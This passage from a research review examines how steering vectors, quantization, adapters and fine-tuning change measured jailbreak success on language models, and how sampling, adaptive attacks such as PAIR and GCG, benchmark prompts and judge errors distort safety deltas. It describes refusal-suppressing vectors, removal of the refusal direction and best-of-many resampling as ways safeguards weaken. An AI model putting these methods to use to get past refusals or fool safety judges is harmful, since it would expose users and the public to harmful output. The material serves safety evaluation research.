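| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues did not test random directions, so the typical shift they found on plain requests could come from steering in any direction. Their average shift for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.9 points, smaller than the 3.8 points that Korznikov and colleagues got from random vectors on the same model and requests. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different layers, strengths and judges.

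The other two controls make that explanation unlikely for the large shifts, because they show that the vector's direction matters. When Li and colleagues reversed the vector's sign, the effects roughly reversed too. The behaviours also served as controls for one another. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the ASR, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it.

Li and colleagues trace the effect to a "refusal direction", the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. Under the first template, vectors that pointed more along this direction lowered the ASR more in every model except the smallest, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. However, the study used only nine vectors per model and measured harm as the slope [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3, which would be zero for a vector that raised the ASR equally with either sign.

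They then ran a control edit, removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction r (of length 1):

v′ = v − (v · r)r

For the five larger models, this typically reduced the average shift by 15% to 25%, so most of the shift remained. Even that reduction may slightly overstate the effect of removing r, because v′ is shorter than v (8% shorter at a cosine of 0.4 with r). Most of the shift may remain because refusal depends on more than one direction, or because later layers restore what the subtraction removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* favours a third explanation, that r was not quite the right direction to remove. In that paper, removing a direction found by optimisation restored safety with little loss of the intended behaviour.

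Korznikov and colleagues found that their 30 most harmful features barely overlapped with the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.027. They studied a different Llama model and a different kind of vector, so both results can be right. Overlap with refusal predicts much of the harm from vectors for traits like sycophancy, but a vector can do harm without that overlap.

### Vectors learned from harmless data

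In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether two vectors learned only from harmless examples were safe. They learned the first, a compliance vector, from 100 everyday instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They learned the second from prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. They tested the steered models on HarmBench's 400 requests, both as written and with an adaptive attack, which keeps revising each request.

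| Model | Vector | Plain requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Compliance | 2% → 38.5% | 73% → 93% |
| Llama-2-7B | JSON | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 88.75% |

The compliance vector also raised Llama-2-7B's ASR under attack from 77% to 95%. The JSON result is more surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. Although the compliance vector was trained on harmless requests, it suppresses refusal, which safety depends on.

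Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a "force multiplier" for attacks, which fits these results better if one counts the requests that still fail than if one counts the points added. The compliance vector cut failed requests to Llama-3-8B by about 37% without the attack (from 98% to 61.5%) and by 74% with it (from 27% to 7%). In points, the compliance vector added 36.5 without the attack and 20 with it, and the JSON vector added 11.5 and 11.75. As with the uncensored merges, a high starting rate under attack left less room for a rise.

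The choice of steering strength probably inflates the compliance results, because Xiong and colleagues chose it partly for a low refusal rate on harmful questions, which was also their safety measure. They tried several strengths on Llama-3-8B, looking for one that combined few refusals with good answers to harmless questions. They settled on about 1.3, where answer quality matched the unsteered model's, and used it for all three models they tested.

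The compliance-vector study included neither random nor reversed vectors, but its proposed remedy also serves as a control. The remedy is a mixed vector, built by the same method from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 4% unsteered, 36% with the compliance vector and 5% with the mixed vector. If both vectors were applied at the same strength, the choice of examples accounts for 31 of the 32 points of increase, and steering by this method is not harmful in itself.

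### Two edits at once

People often combine edits, and then no single reference model is enough. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, used LoRA to train adapters that enable a model to report when someone is steering it. The best of their seven models, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training. They then asked whether a model that detects steering can resist it. They steered Qwen2.5-32B towards compliance, with and without the adapter, on 100 AdvBench requests:

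| Strength | ASR without adapter | ASR with adapter | Gap (points) | Gap beyond the unsteered 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 23% | 22 | 0 |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 32 | 10 |
| 8 | 4% | 37% | 33 | 11 |
| 16 | 13% | 49% | 36 | 14 |
| 32 | 19% | 55% | 36 | 14 |

The last column is a difference in differences, which compares the effect of steering with the adapter to its effect without. At a strength of 16:

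(49 − 23) − (13 − 1) = 26 − 12 = 14 points

The total rise from 1% to 49% therefore has three parts: 22 points from the adapter alone, 12 from steering alone and 14 that appear only when the two are combined. A tester with a single reference model would assign these differently:

- Subtracting the original model's 1% gives +48. Anyone who credits all of it to steering quadruples the 12 points that steering causes by itself.
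- Subtracting the 13% of the original model under the same steering gives +36. This looks like the harm done by the adapter, but 14 of those points need steering as well.
- Subtracting the unsteered adapted model's 23% gives +26 for steering, again including the 14.

A report should list the 14 points separately because neither edit accounts for them alone. Otherwise, a tester will attribute them to whichever edit they treat as the second.

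Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that being able to detect steering doesn't make a model resist it, and the table supports this. But only 10 to 14 points of the 32-to-36-point gap are evidence that the adapter made this model more susceptible to steering, because the other 22 were there before any steering. Those 10 to 14 points are also uncertain. With 100 requests, and treating the four rates as independent, the margin of error on the 14 is about 15 points either way, compared with about 8 on the 22. The results at the four steering strengths aren't independent confirmations, because they share the same requests and unsteered rates.

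Incoherent answers may explain some of the combined effect. On a separate test of factual questions, steering at a strength of 32 made 55% of the answers from the unadapted model incoherent, while adapted models stayed fluent. If the same happened on AdvBench, the adapter may have raised the ASR partly by keeping the answers readable. This is less likely to explain the 10 points at the much lower strength of 4.

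The adapter's own 22 points need a further control. Half of its training examples came from Alpaca, which Fonseca Rivera and Africa included to preserve general ability. Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusals. An adapter trained on only the Alpaca half, for the same number of updates, would show whether learning to detect steering caused any of the damage.

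## What the test asks: prompts, sampling and the definition of success

The size of a safety delta depends on the test as well as the reference model. Agnihotri and colleagues gave an 8-bit version of Qwen3-4B two sets of 300 harmful requests. Compared with the full-precision parent, it complied 1.3 percentage points less often on SORRY-Bench and 4.3 percentage points more often on requests for deception. With so few requests, chance could explain both changes. But the results could also both be right, because the tests estimate different quantities.

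### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, which a tester defines by making three choices:

- the goals, a distribution D of harmful requests that the conclusion should cover
- the success criterion s, a rule that says whether an answer R to a request P counts as harmful
- the test conditions, such as the number of attempts, the model's settings and what an attacker may do to the prompt

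If the tester samples one answer L(P) per request, the estimand is

α = probability that s(L(P), P) = 1, for a request P drawn from D

Nobody can observe α directly, so the ASR estimates it using a list of a few hundred prompts in place of D and the judge J in place of s.

The paper calls its two conditions for comparing ASRs conceptual coherence and measurement validity. For a safety delta, coherence means that the goals, criterion and conditions match, so that only the model differs. Validity means that the prompts and the judge are good stand-ins for D and s. A criterion can be precise without measuring safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule that a computer could apply without error even though it has nothing to do with safety.

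A comparison can be invalid even when both models are given the same test. Suppose a company adds safety examples to its fine-tuning data and some of them come from the benchmark. Only the edited model has then been trained on test items, so the difference between its score and the parent's will overstate the improvement.

### One answer or at least one of many

Studies often leave the number of answers per request unstated, although it can change a delta more than anything else in the test. Let p be the chance that a single sampled answer to a request is harmful. If the answers are independent, the chance that all K of them are harmless is (1 − p)^K, so

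chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Averaging p over the requests gives the one-shot rate. Averaging the second expression gives the at-least-one rate. Take an invented case in which p is 0.001 for every request to the parent and 0.01 for every request to the edited model:

| Answers per request (K) | Parent | Edited model | Safety delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | +0.9 |
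| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | +8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | +53.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100.0% | +36.8 |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |

Every row compares the same two models. In ordinary use, where people send each request once, the delta of 0.9 points means about nine more harmful answers from the edited model per 1,000 such requests. The delta of 54 points is the extra share of these requests that a persistent person could get answered by asking up to 100 times. The delta peaks at about 70 points near K = 255 and then shrinks, because with enough attempts a person can get either model to answer every request.

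Sampling the two models differently can produce an apparent "safety loss" without any edit. In the table, it is 9.4 points when the parent at K = 1 is compared with the same parent at K = 100. Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, GCG. For their own method, they in effect counted a request as a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while GCG had one answer per request. At p = 0.01, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98% of the time.

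Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording to an unedited model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. With one answer per request, a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria rated no answers harmful. With 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used, it rated at least one answer harmful for half the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

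Real requests differ in difficulty, so a tester can't just put a model's average ASR into the formula. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of complying with any request, while another always complies with 1 request in 100 and never with the rest. Both have a one-shot rate of 1%. With 100 answers per request, the first model complies at least once with 63% of requests, while the second stays at 1%. An edit that turned the second model into the first would have a one-shot delta of zero and an at-least-one delta of 62 points.

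In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this spread by assuming that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is small if many requests have a p close to zero. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that more attempts can reverse the ranking of attacks. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that was weaker after one attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

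A developer may instead want to know whether anything will go wrong across a whole deployment. For n different requests answered once each, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance of at least one harmful answer as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This depends heavily on the few requests with the highest p, which a small test can easily miss. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the ten highest values of p in the test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution.

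### Resampling Llama 2

Huang and colleagues argued that some decoding settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues suspected most of the effect came from counting the best of many answers. To check, they gave Llama 2 chat models the same 100 malicious requests under the same 49 decoding settings, but sampled 49 answers per request under each setting. They added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0.

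For the 13-billion-weight model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the at-least-one rate rose steeply with temperature. At low temperatures the model tended to give the same kind of answer each time, so p, the chance of success on one attempt, was close to 0 or 1 for most requests, and repeated attempts rarely changed the result. At higher temperatures p fell for many requests but rose slightly above zero for others. These changes cancelled out in the average, but 49 attempts were enough to produce at least one success for many of the requests with a small p. The one-shot rate of the 7-billion-weight model rose more clearly with temperature, so the flat curve does not hold for every model.

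An edit such as quantization or steering could plausibly act like a rise in sampling temperature, making a model's answers more varied but no more harmful on average. A test that samples one answer per prompt would then show no change, while a test that checks whether at least one of several answers is harmful would show a loss of safety. Reporting both rates would reveal this.

In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the 7-billion-weight model to each of 160 unmodified requests at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, and every additional answer gives a judge another chance to label a harmless answer harmful. Even so, researchers who report how often an attack produces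 at least one harmful answer should also report the rate for unmodified requests with the same number of answers.

One answer per request is enough to estimate the average one-shot rate, with some noise, but it is less reliable for identifying which requests a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels (refusal, partial answer or compliance) on different runs. For Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, the label from a single answer matched the label from repeated sampling in 90.3% of cases.

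### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with 10 requests for each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless, such as one in the adult-content category for tips on using adult dating apps. They checked the ten requests on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. One was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could help with a campaign, without asking it to produce anything.

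Harmless requests can distort a delta in either direction. If a share h of the test requests is really harmful, then

delta = h × (change on harmful requests) + (1 − h) × (change on harmless requests)

Suppose h, the share of prompts that are harmful, is 60%. If an edit raises compliance with the harmful requests by 20 points and both models already answer all the harmless ones, the measured delta is only 12 points. Now suppose the edit doesn't change compliance with the harmful requests but reduces needless refusals, so that the edited model answers 90% of the harmless requests where the parent answered 50%. The delta is then +16 points, which the test counts as a loss of safety even though the model has improved.

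AdvBench and HarmBench may have the opposite fault. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that their requests contain unusually many words and phrases that trigger refusals, such as "commit identity theft", which even unskilled criminals would rarely type. An edit that made a model less sensitive to such phrases could produce a large delta on these sets but a much smaller one on real requests from people with bad intentions.

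### What a fixed list of prompts can miss

As with the uncensored merges, a parent that already fails a test often has little room to get worse, and one that complies with none of the requests has no room to improve. A test is most informative when the parent's score can move in both directions, which may require harder requests for a cautious parent and easier ones for a permissive parent.

An average over topics can also hide a loss confined to a few of them. SORRY-Bench gives its 44 topics equal weight, so if an edit made a model answer every request on a topic it had always refused, the overall ASR would rise by only 100/44, or 2.3 points. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning WildGuard, a model that screens text for harm, raised the overall ASR from 9.2% to 17.1%, but the change was uneven across topics. The rate for malware and hacking rose from 10% to 40%,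 while the rates for disinformation and physical harm stayed at 0%. The percentages suggest that some topics had only about ten prompts, so the 30-point rise may reflect a change on just three prompts.

A single unusual topic can also dominate an average. In Larsen's set, 112 of the 876 requests concerned copyrighted text. Models complied with 46% of these, the highest rate for any topic, and nearly nine in ten received unstable labels. An edit that changed only how often a model complies with requests for song lyrics could therefore move the overall ASR noticeably. Reporting deltas by topic helps, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn against ranking topics by their ASRs, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts across topics.

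### When to rerun an adaptive test

An adaptive test fits its prompts to the model being tested, using that model's answers or internal calculations. If a tester runs one on the parent model and reuses the successful prompts on the edited model, the edited model gets a static test. Those prompts were fitted to the parent, so the comparison favors the edited model.

*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) tested a quantized version of Vicuna 13B both ways, using 56 harmful questions and human labels. The adaptive attacks were PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and AutoDAN and GCG, which search for effective prompts automatically.

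| Test | Parent | Quantized model, parent's prompts | Quantized model, attack rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 33.9% | 44.6% | |
| PAIR | 94.6% | 66.1% | 85.7% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.4% | 92.9% |
| GCG | 92.9% | 42.9% | 66.1% |

With the parent's PAIR prompts, quantization seems to make the model 28.5 points safer. Rerunning the attack reduces this to 8.9 points, or five answers, and on plain questions the quantized model is 10.7 points less safe. Belkhiter and colleagues interpret the 28.5-point difference as greater robustness. A simpler explanation for most of it is that PAIR selected those prompts because they worked on the parent. If the parent sampled its answers at random, some of those prompts might have failed on a second try even against the parent.

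The remaining gap for GCG, 26.8 points, is harder to interpret. GCG relies on gradients, which Agnihotri and colleagues couldn't compute through the quantized model's integer arithmetic, so they built a substitute with the same weights. If an attack works less well on quantized models for technical reasons, those models will look safer.

A tester should rerun the attack on both models whenever one model's answers or gradients helped to choose the prompts. This isn't necessary for templates that people wrote without reference to either model. A tester can also reuse the parent's prompts to test whether jailbreaks already circulating for the parent will work on the edited model.

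Both reruns need the same budget. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B, a rewriting method allowed up to 25 answers per request beat a fictional-story method allowed only one, by 64% to 32%. When each method was allowed up to five answers, the story method won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting method also ran only one search in the second comparison, down from five in parallel, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

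The attack's settings are test conditions too. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR with nine combinations of instructions and number of rounds on 100 HarmBench requests. On Mistral-7B, the best combination had an ASR of 69%, the average was 39.7%, and 88% of requests succeeded under at least one combination. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 75%, 51.6% and 93%. The gap between the two models is 6, 12 or 5 percentage points, depending on which figure a tester compares.

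Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a single piece of text that, added to any request, would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply and its parent refuse. On 426 requests not used in the search, the text widened the gap between the models from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mainly because the parent refused more often. This is evidence that quantization leaves differences an attacker could exploit. The 13.6 points would overestimate the safety that ordinary users lose, because the search selected text that produced a large gap.

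### Small test sets and technical details

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine how routine choices in safety tests affect the results. Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only part of a set. Beyer and colleagues cite published subsets of 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often chosen with little or no explanation. With 75 harmful answers to 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the harmful-answer rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small sets save computing time and can suffice when the effect is large. A rise from 1 harmful answer to 53, as in the 2023 Llama result, would be obvious with far fewer than 330 prompts, but a 5-point difference would not.

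Details of the software can matter as much as the choice of prompts. Llama 2 begins each answer with an invisible whitespace token, so reading the text won't reveal whether the attack software allowed for it. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 HarmBench prompts. The attack's at-least-one rate was 91% when the software allowed for the token and 63% when it didn't.

They then ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small variations in the set-up, again on 100 prompts:

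| Set-up | At-least-one rate | Difference from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Meta's chat template and system prompt, 16-bit weights, strict filter on the attack's tokens | 77% | |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% | +8 |
| Standard filter from the attack software | 78% | +1 |
| Filter that allows unusual characters | 73% | −4 |
| 8-bit weights | 71% | −6 |
| No system prompt | 47% | −30 |

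Only the 8-bit row involves an edit in this report's sense, and the edit has a smaller effect than changing the template. A tester who ran the parent with Hugging Face's template and the 8-bit model with Meta's would get a delta of −14 points instead of −6. The 14-point difference that Beyer and colleagues quote for the 8-bit model combines both changes. With 100 prompts, the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

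Attacks like GCG also try to make the model begin with a fixed opening, usually "Sure, here", and rely on it to continue from there. Beyer and colleagues found that the likelihood of this opening varies widely between models, even for a harmless request, and that it is extremely unlikely for several versions with extra safety training. A model that usually begins its helpful answers another way is harder to attack with this method, and so appears more robust than it is. Fine-tuning often changes how a model opens its answers. Rerunning the attack before and after fine-tuning doesn't remove this bias if the target opening stays the same, so a fair test would use an opening that is natural for each model.

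## How judge errors change the measured difference

Even when a tester gives both models the same requests and reruns the attack on each, the measured difference depends on the judge that labels the answers. Every judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the difference depends on whether the judge makes them equally often for both models.

### How errors enter the rate

A judge can miss a harmful answer or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmful. Let a be the true share of a model's answers that are harmful. A "harmful" label then comes from a harmful answer with probability TPR × a, or from a harmless one with probability FPR × (1 − a), so

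expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a) = FPR + J × a

Here J is Youden's J, which equals TPR − FPR (a number, unlike the judge function J in earlier formulas). If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models, the FPR cancels in the subtraction:

measured delta = J × true delta

Suppose the true rates are 3% for the parent and 15% for the edited model, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on both. The measured rates are then 12.4% and 22.0%. J is 0.80, so the delta shrinks from 12 points to 9.6 but keeps its direction. The ratio shrinks more, from 5 to about 1.8.

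If the error rates differ between the models, the delta can be wrong in either direction. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the judge's net error on a model as

b = FPR × (1 − a) − (1 − TPR) × a

and the measured delta is then the true delta plus b for the edited model minus b for the reference. When harmful answers are rare, false alarms dominate b. If both models have a true rate of 3%, an FPR that is 2% on the parent and 5% on the edited model adds 2.9 points to the delta. A TPR that drops from 0.90 to 0.60 takes away only 0.9.

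### A difference created by the judge alone

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally unsafe, each with a true rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of the answers correctly for both, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These error rates reproduce the example:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy at a true rate of 50% | 80% | 80% |
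| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge calls system B's answers harmful more readily, so it catches more of the harmful ones but also wrongly flags more of the harmless ones. This leaves accuracy and J unchanged but creates a measured difference of 14 points. A study that reports only the judge's overall accuracy therefore hasn't shown that its measured difference is reliable.

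Crayton found a real case of this kind, though with different prompts instead of model edits. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received follow-up messages, some neutral and some pressing them to answer. An automatic scorer decided whether each answer made an unsupported claim. Its F1 score on 288 answers was 0.916, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. But its FPR ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

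On 300 matched cases, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral follow-up, as measured by the scorer. The rise was 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the rise by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The spread in false positive rates is less certain, because a statistical test with 48 answers per prompt could not rule out equal rates. The reference labels also came from another language model, so Crayton measured disagreement between two automatic judges, not error against human judgment.

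### Why an edit can change the judge's error rates

Edits can change the length, tone, format and coherence of a model's answers, and each of these affects judges' verdicts to some degree. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in different styles, which had virtually no effect on human judgments. When answers were rewritten as stories, however, the share of harmful answers that the automated judges missed rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's performance. An edit that made a model answer with stories more often could therefore make it appear safer.

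An answer's tone can also affect a judge's decision. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), 11 language models judged which of two answers was safer. Adding an apologetic opening to one answer shifted the win rate by more than 2% for 9 of the 11 judges and by more than 10% for several. The size of the effect may be different for judges that label one answer at a time.

The evidence on whether answer length biases judges is mixed. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the HarmBench study found lower ASRs when models wrote longer answers, and suggest judge error as a plausible cause. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judge models it tested, far less than studies from 2023 had reported. Its judges were general language models, so older safety classifiers may still have a larger length bias.

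The type of judge matters most when the output is broken text. A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts gibberish as compliance, because it finds none of those phrases. A language model with suitable instructions counts gibberish as harmless, as in Korznikov and colleagues' steering experiments. Huang and colleagues' trained classifier labelled some answers harmful even though they consisted only of special tokens, so the researchers had to filter those answers out.

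*Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows how this error can grow with the strength of an edit. It checked a phrase list against an independent judge on 160 answers, half of them refusals, across eight steering strengths. The list detected only 46 of the 80 refusals. Agreement with the judge fell to 60% at a strength of 10 and to 50% at a strength of 20, the score the list would get if it missed every refusal. In a safety test, every missed refusal would count as a successful attack, so the measured ASR would rise as the text became less coherent. There were only about 20 answers at each strength, but the mechanism is clear.

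*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of unequal judge error on a steered model. Its judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. However, for a control in which the RWKV model was steered in a random direction, the ASR was 32.3% according to the judge and 5.9% (1 of 17 answers) according to the raters. No count out of 17 gives 32.3%, so the judge's figure must come from a different set of answers, and some of the gap may be chance. If most of the gap is judge error, subtracting this control from a steered model's score would understate the steering vector's own effect by up to 26 points.

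People who find that a judge errs mostly in one direction often call their results conservative. *SARSteer* (2025) does so for a steering method meant to make audio models safer. On 500 answers labelled by people, its judge wrongly flagged 43 as harmful and missed only 3 harmful ones. All 43 were refusals followed by harmless related text, such as an explanation of the danger. The paper concludes that the judge overstates risk and therefore understates the method's benefit. That follows if false alarms are at least as common on the steered model as on the unsteered one, which is plausible if steering makes the model add more text to its refusals. If false alarms were more common on the unsteered model, the judge would exaggerate the benefit, and a single table for all 500 answers can't rule this out.

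Judges can also label steered models' answers accurately. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 248 of 250 answers. It only had to recognise refusals of harmless requests, which is easier than recognising harm.

Researchers have shown that style alone changes error rates, and that judges can fail on some steered models. The evidence that error rates also change after fine-tuning, merging or quantization is mostly inferred from those findings. The closest to a direct test is Kaya's 4-bit Qwen model, where hand labels showed a much larger rise in compliance than the automatic judge did, but the hand-labelled figure is too uncertain to rule out chance. In a proper test, people would label answers from a parent model and its edited version without knowing which model wrote each answer, and researchers would then report the judge's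 TPR and FPR for each model.

### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight judges on the same 1,040 answers. They produced the answers by running the GCG attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with all 520 AdvBench requests. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers and GPT-4o with four sets of instructions. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand.

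The measured ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Both extremes come from the same 520 Llama-3 answers, so neither the model nor the attack contributed to the fourfold gap. The judges all counted 918 of the 1,040 answers as failed attacks and 10 as successful ones. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human rater considered harmful.

For a delta, the important question is whether the errors fall evenly on the two models. For two of the classifiers they did not, as the counts reconstructed from the published figures show:

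| Judge | Llama-2: missed / false alarms / total flagged | Llama-3: missed / false alarms / total flagged | Llama-3 minus Llama-2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 22 flagged | 26 flagged | +0.8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 5 / 6 / 23 | 16 / 0 / 10 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 15 / 11 / 18 | 20 / 34 / 40 | +4.2 |

The two models are about equally vulnerable according to hand labels. The HarmBench classifier rates Llama-3 as safer than the other model, while the moderation tool rates it as less safe. Only the moderation tool's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The other six judges' scores for the two models were within a point of each other.

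Of the 16 harmful Llama-3 answers that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool is given only the answer, not the request, and the phrase list classed 32 of its 34 false alarms on Llama-3 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A judge's TPR therefore depends on the mix of topics, and its FPR depends on how the model words its refusals. An edit that shifts a model's compliance from hacking to misinformation, or makes its refusals mention what was requested, could change these rates even though the judge stays the same.

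Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and the moderation tool flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. The human rater counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm, but counted a response about weapons or hacking as harmful if it agreed and offered steps, even if the steps would not work. A rater with a different rule would have counted different verdicts as errors. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

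The cutoff for calling an answer harmful had as large an effect as the choice of judge. With one GPT-4o judge that scores harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, gave 1.3%. Another judge with a 0 to 10 scale gave 5.6% to 6.2% at every cutoff tried, because it rarely gave scores in the middle. Cutoffs can also hide an edit's effect. If fine-tuning moved 40 of 400 answers from a score of 2 to a score of 4, the delta would be 10 percentage points with a cutoff of 3 and zero with a cutoff of 5.

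Large effects are detectable despite judge errors. Wan and colleagues also edited both models by removing the refusal direction from their activations. Every judge gave the edited models a far higher ASR than the unedited models under GCG, though for Llama-3 the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge. Nobody labelled the edited models' answers by hand, so it is unknown which judge came closest to the true gap.

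### Is a judge no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that judges do only slightly better than chance when models are under attack. It tested Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-weight Gemma and Qwen3-32B on 100 HarmBench requests, both plain and with four kinds of attack. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and had Labelbox workers label 4,272 more, then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

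The paper's figures are inconsistent in three places. The abstract gives 6,642 labels, which matches the sum of the two batches, but the list of contributions gives 6,442. The text describes 1,437 answers as harmful ("78%") and 5,205 as harmless ("22%"), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, rather than the counts, because the paper also reports that the number of answers falls steadily from the least harmful score to the most harmful. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy over all 100 requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

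The headline result depends on which answers people labelled. To save effort, the researchers first ran a separate judge, a fine-tuned model from the StrongREJECT project, and had people label only the answers it flagged as harmful. Every harmless answer in the dataset is therefore one that this judge got wrong. The dataset lacks the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test and that almost any judge gets right.

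A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which answers it is tested on. Suppose models give 10,000 answers, and the first judge flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are truly harmful. A second judge that is right about 55% of the flagged answers and all 9,000 of the others is 95.5% accurate on the whole test, but on the flagged answers alone it looks little better than random guessing. Checking only the flagged answers also makes it impossible to estimate how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

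However, a judge can be accurate on the whole test and still give a misleading ASR. Assuming the first judge in the same example missed no harmful answers, it classifies about 92% of all answers correctly, but its labels give an ASR of 10% when the true rate is 2.2%. If the 22% figure is right, nearly four in five of the flagged answers in the real dataset were harmless too. Although "coin flip" fairly describes how these judges handle only difficult answers, not ordinary ones, the difficult answers can still determine the ASR.

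The accuracy figures come from a subset of 2,746 answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and attack, so accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of the large Gemma's, which gives J values of −0.10 and +0.16. Some combinations of model and attack had only about 105 labelled answers even before balancing, so this gap is only suggestive. The study included no edited models, so it can't show whether J differs as much between a parent model and its fine-tuned version.

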